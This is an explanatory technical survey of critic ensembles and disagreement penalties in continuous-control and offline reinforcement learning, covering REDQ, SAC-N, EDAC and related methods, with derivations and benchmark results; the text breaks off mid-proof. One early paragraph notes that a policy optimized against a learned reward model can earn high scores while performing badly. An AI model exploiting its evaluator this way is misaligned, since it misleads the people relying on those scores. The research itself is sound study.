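# Critic ensembles and disagreement penalties in continuous control and offline reinforcement learning

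## Actors, critics and how a policy exploits its critic's errors

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the program observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), picks an action (a torque for each motor) and receives a numerical reward. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy. The goal of training is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the current step on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. When the actions are real numbers rather than choices from a finite list, the problem is called continuous control.

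An action's return isn't known in advance, so actor-critic methods learn to predict it. One network, the critic, estimates the return. Another, the actor, is the policy, and training pushes it toward actions the critic scores highly. The critic overestimates the return of some actions, so training also pushes the policy toward those. A common defence is to train several critics, or several models of the environment, and lower an action's score where they disagree. It is unclear whether this penalty keeps the policy where predictions are accurate or only makes it cautious.

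The problem matters for AI alignment because developers also train language models and other systems against learned evaluators, such as a reward model fitted to human ratings. A policy optimized against such an evaluator can receive high scores while performing badly.

### Training an actor against a critic

The Q-function of a policy π, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

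$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(s').$$

Critic training turns this identity into a regression problem. Each recorded transition contains a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training adjusts the critic $Q_\theta(s,a)$ to reduce its squared distance from the target $y = r + \gamma Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in $s'$. The weights $\theta'$ are a slowly updated copy of $\theta$, which stops the target from shifting at every step. Because the target contains a value estimate, the critic learns from its own earlier output, a process called bootstrapping.

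With a handful of actions, a program can score them all and take the best. With continuous torques it cannot, and the actor does the job of the maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write the update for an actor $\pi_\phi$ as

$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right].$$

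The left-hand factor is how the critic's score changes with the action, and the right-hand factor is how the action changes with the actor's weights. Their product gives a direction for the weights that raises the score. In theory, $Q$ is the policy's true Q-function, but in practice it is the learned critic because the true function is unavailable. The formula uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action, so an error that adds the same constant to every action's score in a state doesn't affect the actor's update. But even a small error can redirect the update if it changes the slope at the action the actor chooses.

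### How maximization turns noise into overestimation

Suppose ten actions are equally good and the critic's estimate of each is off by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten is on average about 1.54 above the true value. With two actions the excess is 0.56, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. The inequality $\mathbb{E}[\max_a X_a] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a]$ holds for any random scores $X_a$. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, discusses it under the names "maximization bias" and "optimizer's curse". *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, since a maximum is a convex function of its inputs.

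In the ten-action case, all actions are equally good, so the critic's errors make the value estimate wrong but don't make the policy worse. The policy gets worse when actions differ in quality and a large error raises the estimate for a bad action above that for a good one.

An actor takes small gradient steps and never compares ten options side by side, so it is fair to ask whether the bias carries over. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does, under some assumptions. Imagine two updates of the same small size from the same starting policy. One follows the learned critic and yields $\pi_{\text{approx}}$; the other follows the true Q-function and yields $\pi_{\text{true}}$. For small enough steps, each does at least as well as the other by the measure it climbed. If the critic does not, on average, underrate $\pi_{\text{true}}$, the inequalities link up, with all values averaged over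 states:

$$Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \;\ge\; Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{approx}}).$$

Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that the critic overrates the policy that its own slope produced. The middle link is an assumption. Pessimism means using a value deliberately set below the critics' average prediction, and if that value is low enough, the assumption fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

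Fujimoto and colleagues then looked for the effect in DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm of the time, on two simulated walking tasks. They averaged the critic's value estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both tasks. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) still attributes this bias to the policy exploiting the critic's errors, and *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposes new targets to reduce it.

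### Bootstrapping, and the difference that new data make

An error in the value estimates at one state can spread to the states that lead to it. In a toy example from Murphy, moving right from state A ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, which offers many actions, each with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Going left is therefore worse by 0.1 on average. But after a few samples, some action at B will have a positive average reward by chance. The target for going left uses the maximum of the estimates at B, so it is too high, and the learner may go left.

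Over long horizons these errors add up. Fujimoto and colleagues unroll the recursion and find that, if each update leaves a residual error δ, the critic approximates the discounted sum of $r - \delta$ instead of $r$. With γ = 0.99, a constant-sign residual of size 0.1 at every step shifts the value by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The actor can make this worse by adopting an overrated action, because the next target then includes that action's inflated value and can raise the estimate further.

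A critic's value estimates can also diverge without any maximization. Murphy describes a classic counterexample with seven states in which every reward is 0, the policy under evaluation never changes, and the critic can represent the correct values (0 everywhere) exactly, yet its weights diverge to infinity. The divergence comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation (a formula or network in place of a table of values) and off-policy data (data that another policy collected). Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. Offline training with neural critics has all three by construction, and a remedy aimed only at the maximization may not prevent this kind of failure.

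In online training, where the policy keeps interacting with the environment, a false peak in the critic tends not to last. The policy tries the overrated action and gets less reward than the critic's estimate implied. The transition enters the replay buffer (the store of past experience sampled for training), and later updates lower the estimate. This correction is incomplete. The overestimation in DDPG appeared during online training, presumably because the policy finds new errors while new data correct the old ones.

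In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm gets a fixed dataset and may not act in the environment until training is over. The dataset supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ for each target, but $a'$ comes from the policy being trained. As the policy changes, $a'$ can become an out-of-distribution action, one unlike any in the dataset for that state. The critic must then extrapolate a value for $a'$, the actor is trained toward the actions with the highest extrapolated values, and those values enter the next targets. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, say the basic difficulty of the offline setting is that feedback from the environment can never correct this error.

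### From two critics to an ensemble

Most of the methods that follow modify soft actor-critic (SAC). *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents its standard form. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and its objective adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the reward, with a weight α that the algorithm tunes automatically. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their values, both in the actor's update and in the target, which becomes $y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right)$. The minimum comes from Fujimoto and colleagues. They had first tried the usual remedy from discrete problems, in which the current network picks the action and its slow copy evaluates it, but in an actor-critic the two networks were too similar for this to help much. They accepted that the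 minimum may underestimate values, reasoning that the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread the error through its updates. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn even a 21-dimensional humanoid task with one critic, but that a second critic sped up training significantly, especially on harder tasks.

For two critics the minimum is already a penalty on disagreement. The lower of two numbers equals their mean minus half the gap between them, and half the gap is their standard deviation (dividing by two, the number of critics). *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, which calls the two-critic minimum the most used countermeasure, writes the general form as

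$$Q^{\beta}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - \beta\, Q^{\sigma}(s,a),$$

with $Q^\mu$ the mean of the critics, $Q^\sigma$ their spread and β the degree of pessimism. The two-critic minimum is the case β = 1. A value of this kind, meant to lie below the truth, is a lower confidence bound, and taking the lowest of many critics gives roughly the same thing with a larger β.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. For a state and action in the dataset, the training loss pulls every member's prediction toward a target, so the predictions become similar. For an action absent from the data, no term in the loss sets the prediction, so each member's output depends on its starting weights and how it generalizes. An and colleagues tested this with ten critics on data from a simulated running robot and found that the critics' predictions differed more for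 uniformly random actions than for the actions of the policy that had collected the data. Researchers usually interpret this spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as more data is collected. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected.

Critics that share an architecture, a dataset and often a common target can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and then the spread of their estimates is small where the error is large. Agreement on the dataset does not guarantee accuracy either, because the critics agree there by fitting similar targets, and a bootstrapped target can itself be wrong.

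### What the D4RL datasets contain

Nearly all the offline evidence comes from one benchmark. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released datasets of recorded behaviour together with simulators in which to test the resulting policies. The most used part covers three simulated bodies: Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah (a flat running robot). Each comes with several kinds of data:

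- "random": a million steps from a randomly initialized policy
- "medium": a million steps from a SAC policy whose training stopped early
- "medium-replay": everything in the replay buffer up to the point where the policy reached the medium level, between about 100,000 and 200,000 steps
- "medium-expert": two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy

In the harder AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze for a reward that arrives only at the goal. The data show it walking between other places, so a good policy has to stitch together pieces of different routes. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball, and one version provides only 25 human demonstrations per task. The benchmark is still in use. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation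 Models* (2026) uses the medium and medium-expert locomotion data, and *GoldenStart* (2026) uses AntMaze and Adroit.

The normalized score is 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return). On the three locomotion bodies, the expert is a SAC agent trained online, so online SAC scores 100 by definition. When Fu and colleagues trained SAC on the fixed medium datasets, it scored −4.3 on HalfCheetah and 0.8 on Hopper. On Walker2d its raw return was 44, against 4,592 online. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 36.1 on HalfCheetah and 29.0 on Hopper, so even with the minimum over two critics, SAC did far worse than copying a mediocre policy. Offline SAC did better on the random data for HalfCheetah and Hopper (30.5 and 11.3) than on the medium data. These scores are averages over only three training runs, but they are consistent with extrapolation error as the cause,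 because random behaviour is poor but covers a wider range of actions, so the critic has to extrapolate less.

Fu and colleagues also concede that D4RL does not cover randomness in the environment in depth, so results on it are weak evidence about how a penalty behaves when aleatoric uncertainty is large.

### Three claims to keep apart

A good score for a penalized method invites three different conclusions.

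The simplest claim about a policy is that it earns a high return. Running the policy in the simulator shows whether it does, and a D4RL score measures only this return.

Testing the further claim that the policy stays where the critic is accurate requires comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns at the states and actions the policy visits. A policy can pass this test and still get low returns, for instance by reproducing mediocre behaviour that the dataset covers well. It can also perform well despite failing the test, if the critic's values are badly wrong but still increase toward better actions.

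The last claim is that the critic's value matches the return. The two can match on average even when the critic is badly wrong about particular actions, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. They can also differ by a constant 100 points without changing the actor's update. Penalized critics shouldn't be expected to match the return exactly, since the penalty is designed to lower their values. A fairer test is whether policies with higher returns also receive higher values, because someone choosing between policies without access to the environment would have to rely on that.

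## REDQ: ensembles as a way to control bias while new data arrive

When a policy tries an overrated action in online training, it collects data that correct the estimate. Marking unfamiliar actions as risky is therefore less necessary, and penalizing them heavily could keep the policy from discovering good ones. On one view, the ensemble's purpose online is to keep the critic's bias (its average signed error) small and even across states and actions. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed the REDQ algorithm for this purpose and measured the bias directly.

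### Why extra updates make the bias worse

The update-to-data ratio is the number of critic updates per environment step. Standard SAC uses a ratio of 1. A higher ratio lets the critic learn more from each step, which matters when steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO, 2019) used a ratio of 20 to 40. It trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and adds simulated experience from it to the real data. MBPO needed far fewer real steps than SAC, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a method without a dynamics model could match it.

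Raising SAC's ratio of updates to environment steps wasn't enough. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SAC did slightly better with 5 or 10 updates per step but much worse with 20. Bootstrapping uses the critic's own estimates as training targets, so at a ratio of 20 an error can compound over 20 updates before the next real transition arrives.

### The algorithm step by step

REDQ keeps SAC's entropy bonus and slowly updated critic copies. It trains N = 10 critics from different random starting weights and repeats this cycle:

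1. Take one action in the environment and store the transition in the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch of 256 stored transitions, and pick M = 2 of the ten critics at random.
3. Compute one target per transition from the lower of the two critics' values, and train all ten critics toward it:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i \in \mathcal{M}} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new batch and a new pair each time, until the critics have had G = 20 updates.
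5. Update the actor once, toward actions with a high average score over all ten critics.

With N = M = 2 and G = 1, REDQ is almost exactly SAC. The agent acts at random for the first 5,000 steps without any training, because SAC with an update-to-data ratio of 20 could diverge completely when it started from very little data.

As in SAC, the minimum in step 3 is a penalty on disagreement. Averaged over all possible pairs, the target uses

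$$\bar{Q}(s',a') - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta(s',a'),$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the mean of the ten critics and δ is the average absolute difference between two of them. But the actor climbs $\bar{Q}$ itself, with nothing subtracted. Disagreement about an action can lower its score only indirectly, through earlier targets. This would be an odd design for keeping a policy inside familiar territory. It makes sense if the minimum is there to cancel overestimation in the targets.

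### What M and N control

Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified REDQ with finitely many actions and a table of values instead of networks. Its target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{j \in \mathcal{M}} Q^j(s',a')$. They write each critic's estimate as the true value plus an error, $Q^j(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + e^j_{sa}$, and assume that the errors have mean zero, are independent of one another, and have the same distribution for every critic at a given state and action. They define the bias $Z$ as the amount by which this target exceeds the target computed from the true values.

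Their Theorem 1 has four parts:

- For a fixed M, the expected bias does not depend on N.
- With M = 1, the expected bias is zero or positive.
- Raising M never raises the expected bias.
- If the errors have an upper limit, some M is large enough to make the expected bias negative.

In the proof, any two critics have the same joint distribution as any other two, so the number of other critics in the ensemble does not affect the expected bias. The case M = 1 is the standard inequality for the maximum of noisy scores. Adding a critic to a minimum cannot raise it, and with enough critics the minimum for each action approaches the lowest value the errors allow.

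If the critics' errors for a single action are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected minimum of M errors is 0 for M = 1, −0.56 for M = 2 and −1.54 for M = 10. With M = 2 it stays at −0.56 whether the ensemble has ten critics or a hundred. The extra critics reduce variance for the actor, which follows the average of all N critics. The error in that average has variance 1/N, so with ten critics it is a tenth of a single critic's. The target uses a single random pair and has a variance of 0.68 at any N. A second theorem shows that if the target were averaged over all pairs instead, its variance would fall to zero as N grew.

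The same M can overestimate or underestimate, depending on how many actions compete. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, had worked out the bias exactly for A equally good actions, errors spread uniformly between −τ and τ, and a minimum over K critics:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = \gamma\tau\left(1 - 2\prod_{i=1}^{A} \frac{i}{i + 1/K}\right).$$

For ten actions, this gives a bias of +0.82γτ with one critic, +0.46γτ with two, almost zero with four and −0.50γτ with ten. Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over its whole ensemble, so the ensemble size sets both the bias and the variance, while REDQ has a separate setting for each.

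Lan and colleagues also showed that zero bias isn't always best for online learning. They used a variant of the toy problem in which going left leads to a state with many noisy actions. When those actions had an average reward of +0.1, ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates, found the best policy fastest, while Double Q-learning, an older method that underestimates, settled on a worse one. When the average reward was −0.1, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. Overestimation draws the learner toward noisy regions, which helps if those regions are good.

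Theorem 1 assumes that the critics' errors are independent and average zero, which is a strong assumption for neural critics. REDQ's ten critics learn from the same buffer and the same targets, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The errors also stop averaging zero once a biased target enters training. Suppose each state had only one action and the critics had fresh errors of standard deviation σ everywhere. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.56σ per target would build up to about 56σ, and the shortfall from a minimum over ten critics would build up to about 152σ. In real training, the actor's search for overrated actions pushes the estimates up. The theorem is therefore a good guide to the direction in which M moves the bias, but not to how large the bias will be.

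### Measuring the bias

Chen and colleagues tested REDQ on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with five training runs each. To measure bias, they ran episodes with the current policy from varied starting states. For every state and action visited, they compared the ensemble's average estimate with the discounted return the policy then collected (the Monte Carlo return). They divided the difference by the absolute value of the average return so that early and late training could be compared. The mean of this normalized bias shows whether the critic overestimates or underestimates on average, and the standard deviation shows how much the bias varies across states and actions.

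The REDQ paper compares REDQ with SAC at 20 updates per step and with an averaging variant, which trains ten critics and uses their mean in the target. REDQ learned fastest. Through most of training, its bias was slightly negative and nearly constant, with a standard deviation close to zero. SAC's average bias fluctuated during training and varied widely between runs, and its bias was also very uneven across state-action pairs. The averaging variant fell between the two on Ant and Humanoid, the hardest tasks.

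REDQ's bias had the lowest standard deviation on all four tasks, which is consistent with this ranking. A small average bias can't explain the ranking, because plain averaging had a mean bias slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on Ant, and SAC did on Humanoid. But the comparison doesn't prove that a more even bias caused the faster learning, since a policy that fails erratically also produces erratic returns, which are harder for any critic to fit.

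The evenness of the bias should matter because uneven errors can change how actions rank. If two actions in a state are worth 10 and 9, a critic that underestimates both by 5 still ranks them correctly. If it instead underestimates only the better one, by 2, it ranks the wrong action higher, even though its average error is only −1. A constant offset also usually does little harm in bootstrapping, because it shifts every target by the same amount. The exception is the end of an episode, where the target is the reward alone. If falling over ends the episode, a large negative offset makes continuing to walk look worse than it is but leaves the value of falling unchanged.

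The measured standard deviation is only a proxy for what matters to the actor's update, which depends on comparing actions within one state. The measurement takes one action per visited state, so it mixes differences between states with differences between actions. It also covers only the states and actions that the current policy visits. The results therefore support the claim that REDQ controls bias on those states and actions, but they don't show whether the critics' disagreement is large where their predictions are wrong.

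### Returns and ablations

The table shows average returns at the end of training, with SAC at its standard ratio of 1.

| Task and environment steps | SAC | MBPO | REDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 125,000 | 2,404 | 3,131 | 3,517 |
| Walker2d, 300,000 | 2,556 | 3,537 | 4,589 |
| Ant, 300,000 | 2,485 | 5,774 | 5,369 |
| Humanoid, 300,000 | 1,633 | 4,199 | 4,674 |

On average, REDQ performed 1.4 times as well as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as well at the end. It had 26% to 70% as many parameters, and MBPO took about 75% longer to run. On Hopper, REDQ reached a return of 3,500 in 116,000 steps, while SAC needed 933,000. So on these tasks, an agent could learn quickly without a learned model of the environment, provided that something kept the bias under control.

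The ablations, run on Ant, mostly match the theory. Increasing the number of critics from 2 to 15 generally gave a steadier average bias, a lower standard deviation and higher returns, and five critics already helped a lot. Raising M lowered the average bias, and M = 2 performed best. When Chen and colleagues took the minimum over the whole ensemble, as Maxmin Q-learning does, any ensemble larger than three developed a strongly negative bias and became unstable. Lan and colleagues had used up to nine critics successfully, but on simple games with few actions.

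Chen and colleagues also tested averaging the target over all pairs. This did worse than using random pairs on Ant and Hopper, about the same on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. The Ant and Hopper results seem to conflict with the idea that less variance is always better. They suggest that the randomness may reduce early overfitting or help exploration.

### Fewer critics, and learned pessimism

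Training REDQ's ten critics takes a lot of computation. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with two critics that use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. This method, DroQ, matched REDQ's returns on Walker2d and Ant, beat it on Hopper and fell slightly behind on Humanoid, and it kept the bias about as close to zero. On Ant, the critic updates for one environment step took 913 milliseconds with DroQ, 2,277 with REDQ, and 848 with SAC at the same ratio of updates to environment steps.

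DroQ shows that ten separately trained networks aren't necessary, but not that ensembles are unnecessary. Each dropout pattern gives a slightly different network, so a dropout critic resembles a large ensemble with shared weights, which is how Hiraoka and colleagues derive the method. The normalization may also explain much of DroQ's performance. A single dropout critic without it learned much more slowly than DroQ on every task except Hopper, though that version also lacked the minimum over critics.

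*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ensemble but replaces the fixed minimum with a rule learned during training. The method, AEA, uses $\bar{Q} + \bar\kappa\,\delta$ in the target and $\bar{Q} + \kappa\,\delta$ for the actor, where δ is again the average gap between two critics. REDQ corresponds, on average over pairs, to $\bar\kappa = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\kappa = 0$. When most targets in a batch lie below the actor's value estimates, AEA raises $\bar\kappa$ and lowers κ, which brings the targets and estimates closer together. When most lie above, it lowers $\bar\kappa$ and raises κ. The learned $\bar\kappa$ was negative, while κ usually stayed near or above zero. Both varied considerably between tasks, which suggests that no single M suits every task.

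Werge and colleagues argue that REDQ wastes information because the variance of the minimum over one pair doesn't shrink as critics are added. They prove that AEA's target does better in large ensembles, assuming very wide networks and independent errors, but concede that a shared replay buffer violates the independence assumption. The weak results of REDQ's all-pairs version are a reason not to rely too heavily on the variance argument. AEA's update rule also compares estimates only with other estimates, never with measured returns, so it could settle where the estimate and target agree but are both wrong.

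### Large regularized critics

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) posed a more serious challenge to REDQ by dropping the minimum altogether. Its method, BRO, trains critics with about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size for SAC, and stabilizes them with layer normalization, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and periodic resets of all the networks. BRO uses the mean of its two critics in both the targets and the actor's update, and removing the minimum did not bring overestimation back. Restoring the minimum was one of the three changes that hurt BRO most, along with shrinking the critic and cutting the update-to-data ratio from 10 to 1.

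The choice of network had a large effect on bias. On simulated dogs with 38 motors, BRO's critics had an average value of 58 and the policy's return was 764. With a plain network in the same algorithm, the average value was about 120,000 and the return was 167. The maximum return per episode in these tasks is 1,000, so the plain critic's values were impossibly high. Nauman and colleagues also found that a 26-million-parameter critic at a ratio of 1 clearly outperformed a small one at a ratio of 15, in a third of the time.

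*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SimbaV2, which rescales its networks' weights and internal features to unit length. SimbaV2's performance kept improving as the update-to-data ratio rose from 1 to 8, without a large ensemble or resets. A variant without this normalization did not benefit from higher ratios. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists 20 as the highest reported ratio for REDQ and DroQ, and describes another normalized version of SAC that reached 32.

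Dropping the minimum isn't safe for every critic. *ADDQ* (2025) tested several target rules in a version of SAC that predicts the distribution of returns. On simulated robots, the two-critic minimum beat both a single critic and an adaptive weighting of two critics by a wide margin. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that a critic needs some protection against runaway values, and strong regularization can provide it with fewer drawbacks than pessimism. If so, REDQ's ensemble helped more by fixing a problem with network training than by accounting for missing knowledge, which fits the bias-control view.

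### Where REDQ stands now

REDQ is still competitive among methods with large ensembles of small critics. Werge and colleagues ran it on 14 tasks with ten critics, an update-to-data ratio of 20 and 300,000 environment steps. It beat AEA on four of them: Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and a running cheetah. Most of the other gaps were modest, but on a task where a one-legged robot must stand, AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. The comparison also included SAC with a minimum over all ten critics. Its final return on Ant was 1, compared with 4,828 for REDQ, though on Humanoid it came close to REDQ (5,341 against 5,404). These results fairly strongly confirm, on newer versions of the tasks, that a minimum over many critics is usually far too pessimistic online.

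REDQ is no longer the leading method for sample efficiency. On Lee and colleagues' 57 tasks, at low update-to-data ratios, SimbaV2 had an average normalized score of 0.892, against 0.731 for BRO and 0.554 for SAC. Their results table omits REDQ, and Nauman and colleagues did not include it in their baselines, so how far it trails the leading methods is uncertain. The evidence that it trails them is indirect. Nauman and colleagues describe CrossQ, which relies on normalization, as having outperformed ensemble approaches, and SimbaV2 scored somewhat higher than CrossQ on the five tasks on which both were tested.

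Work from 2026 has moved on to learned representations, which are features trained to predict rewards and next states. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) treats SimbaV2 and the representation-based MR.Q as the strong baselines and reports better sample efficiency than both on many difficult tasks. In *Beyond Isolation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine such features with a normalized network and a modified replay buffer, and none of these three components is a critic ensemble. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that adding a learned feature network to REDQ raised its Humanoid return at 150,000 steps from 2,641 to 5,011.

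Later systems use REDQ as a component. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, adapted its random-subset minimum to teams of agents, where overestimation grows with team size. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses REDQ offline, with the original ten critics and random pairs. It treats REDQ mainly as a way to stabilize the critic, separate from deliberate pessimism about the dataset, and an ablation that replaced REDQ with standard SAC showed that its role was secondary.

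## SAC-N and EDAC: the lowest of many critics as a confidence bound

Taking the minimum over many critics can work very well on fixed datasets, even though a minimum over ten ruined online training on Ant. In 2021, An and colleagues built two offline methods on this minimum. SAC-N is soft actor-critic with N critics instead of two. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) adds a term to the critics' loss so that a smaller ensemble is enough.

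An and colleagues object that earlier offline algorithms discourage the policy from taking unfamiliar actions even when the critic could predict their values well. Some of these algorithms keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, which requires a good model of that policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the leading method at the time, pushes down the values of actions that the current critic favours and pushes up the values of recorded actions. Suppose a dataset contains torques of 0.2 and 0.4 for some state, with similar results. A torque of 0.3 isn't in the data, but a network can interpolate its value at little risk. A torque of −0.9 is much riskier. An and colleagues use disagreement between critics to tell such actions apart, aiming to be pessimistic about −0.9 but not about 0.3.

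### The update

SAC-N trains every critic toward the same target,

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_{\theta'_j}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a'|s')\right), \qquad a' \sim \pi_\phi(s'),$$

and trains the actor to maximize

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\; a \sim \pi_\phi(s)}\left[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_{\theta_j}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. With N = 2 this is ordinary SAC.

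SAC-N takes the minimum over the whole ensemble in both the actor's objective and the critics' target, whereas REDQ's actor maximizes the ensemble average. In the actor's objective, the minimum directly lowers the score of actions on which the critics disagree. In the target, it lowers the value of any action that leads to a state where the critics disagree about the policy's next action. Bootstrapping carries that reduction back to earlier states, so SAC-N also penalizes actions that lead to uncertainty several steps later.

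### From the minimum to a multiple of the spread

Suppose the critics' values for one action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ. Then $Q_j = m + \sigma Z_j$, where each $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable. The normal distribution is symmetric, so if the highest of N such variables averages $c(N)$, the lowest averages $-c(N)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j Q_j\right] = m - c(N)\,\sigma.$$

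That leaves $c(N)$. The standard normal distribution function Φ converts each $Z_j$ into a percentile between 0 and 1. These percentiles are uniformly distributed, and the highest of N uniform draws averages N/(N + 1). Converting this average back gives $\Phi^{-1}(N/(N+1))$, which is too low (1.34 for ten critics, when the exact value is 1.54) because $\Phi^{-1}$ gets steeper and steeper near 1. An and colleagues use a corrected version from a 1982 statistics paper by Royston:

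$$c(N) \approx \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right).$$

This gives about 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten and 3.03 for 500, so going from ten critics to 500 only roughly doubles the penalty. The growth keeps slowing, since $c(N)$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, and a penalty of four standard deviations would require well over 10,000 critics.

The derivation assumes independent critics, and the penalty does not account for errors they all share. *SPQR*, a later ensemble method, is motivated by the lack of any theoretical guarantee that earlier ways of diversifying critics make them independent. SAC-N's shared target makes independence even less plausible, and *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that shared targets can turn the intended penalty into a bonus.

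An and colleagues also measured the penalty directly, as the critics' mean minus their minimum, in the HalfCheetah experiment where ten critics disagreed more about random actions than about those of the data-collecting policy. The penalty closely followed the standard deviation, as the formula predicts, and the difference in penalty between the two kinds of action grew as they added critics. But uniformly random torques are an easy test, because an actor leaves the data by small gradient steps and the penalty first has to work on actions just beyond the recorded ones.

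### Where the critics fail to disagree

SAC-N used 10 critics on HalfCheetah and 20 on most Walker2d datasets, but 200 to 500 on Hopper. Training 10 critics and multiplying their spread by three would offset the slow growth of $c(N)$, but An and colleagues found another problem: critics can respond to a change in the action in nearly the same way. On Hopper's medium data, they varied N and recorded the lowest cosine similarity between any two critics' action-gradients (1 means the gradients point in the same direction). Performance was much worse when even the least similar pair was closely aligned.

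To see why, take a recorded action $a$ on which all critics agree, and move a short distance $k$ in the direction of a unit vector $w$. Let $g_j = \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ be the gradient of critic $j$. If each critic is roughly linear near $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\left(Q_j(s,a+kw)\right) \approx \mathrm{Var}_j\left(Q_j(s,a) + k\,w^\top g_j\right) = k^2\, w^\top V w,$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. The first term drops out because it is the same for every critic. The spread near the data therefore depends only on how much the critics' slopes differ. The smallest eigenvalue of $V$, written $\lambda_{\min}$, is the variance of the slopes in the direction where they differ least. If it is close to zero, the critics barely disagree along that direction, and multiplying their spread by three makes little difference.

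Proposition 1 in the EDAC paper makes the link to alignment precise. It assumes that all gradients have length 1 and that the least similar pair has cosine similarity $1 - \epsilon$. With $d$ action dimensions, the variance along the least varied direction $w_{\min}$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}_j\left(Q_j(s,a+kw_{\min})\right) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon.$$

The bound follows from the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of $V$. For unit vectors, this equals $1 - \|\bar g\|^2$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. If every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, then $\|\bar g\|^2$ is at least $1 - \frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$, so the total variance is at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$. The smallest of the $d$ eigenvalues cannot exceed their average, which is at most $\frac{N-1}{dN}\epsilon$.

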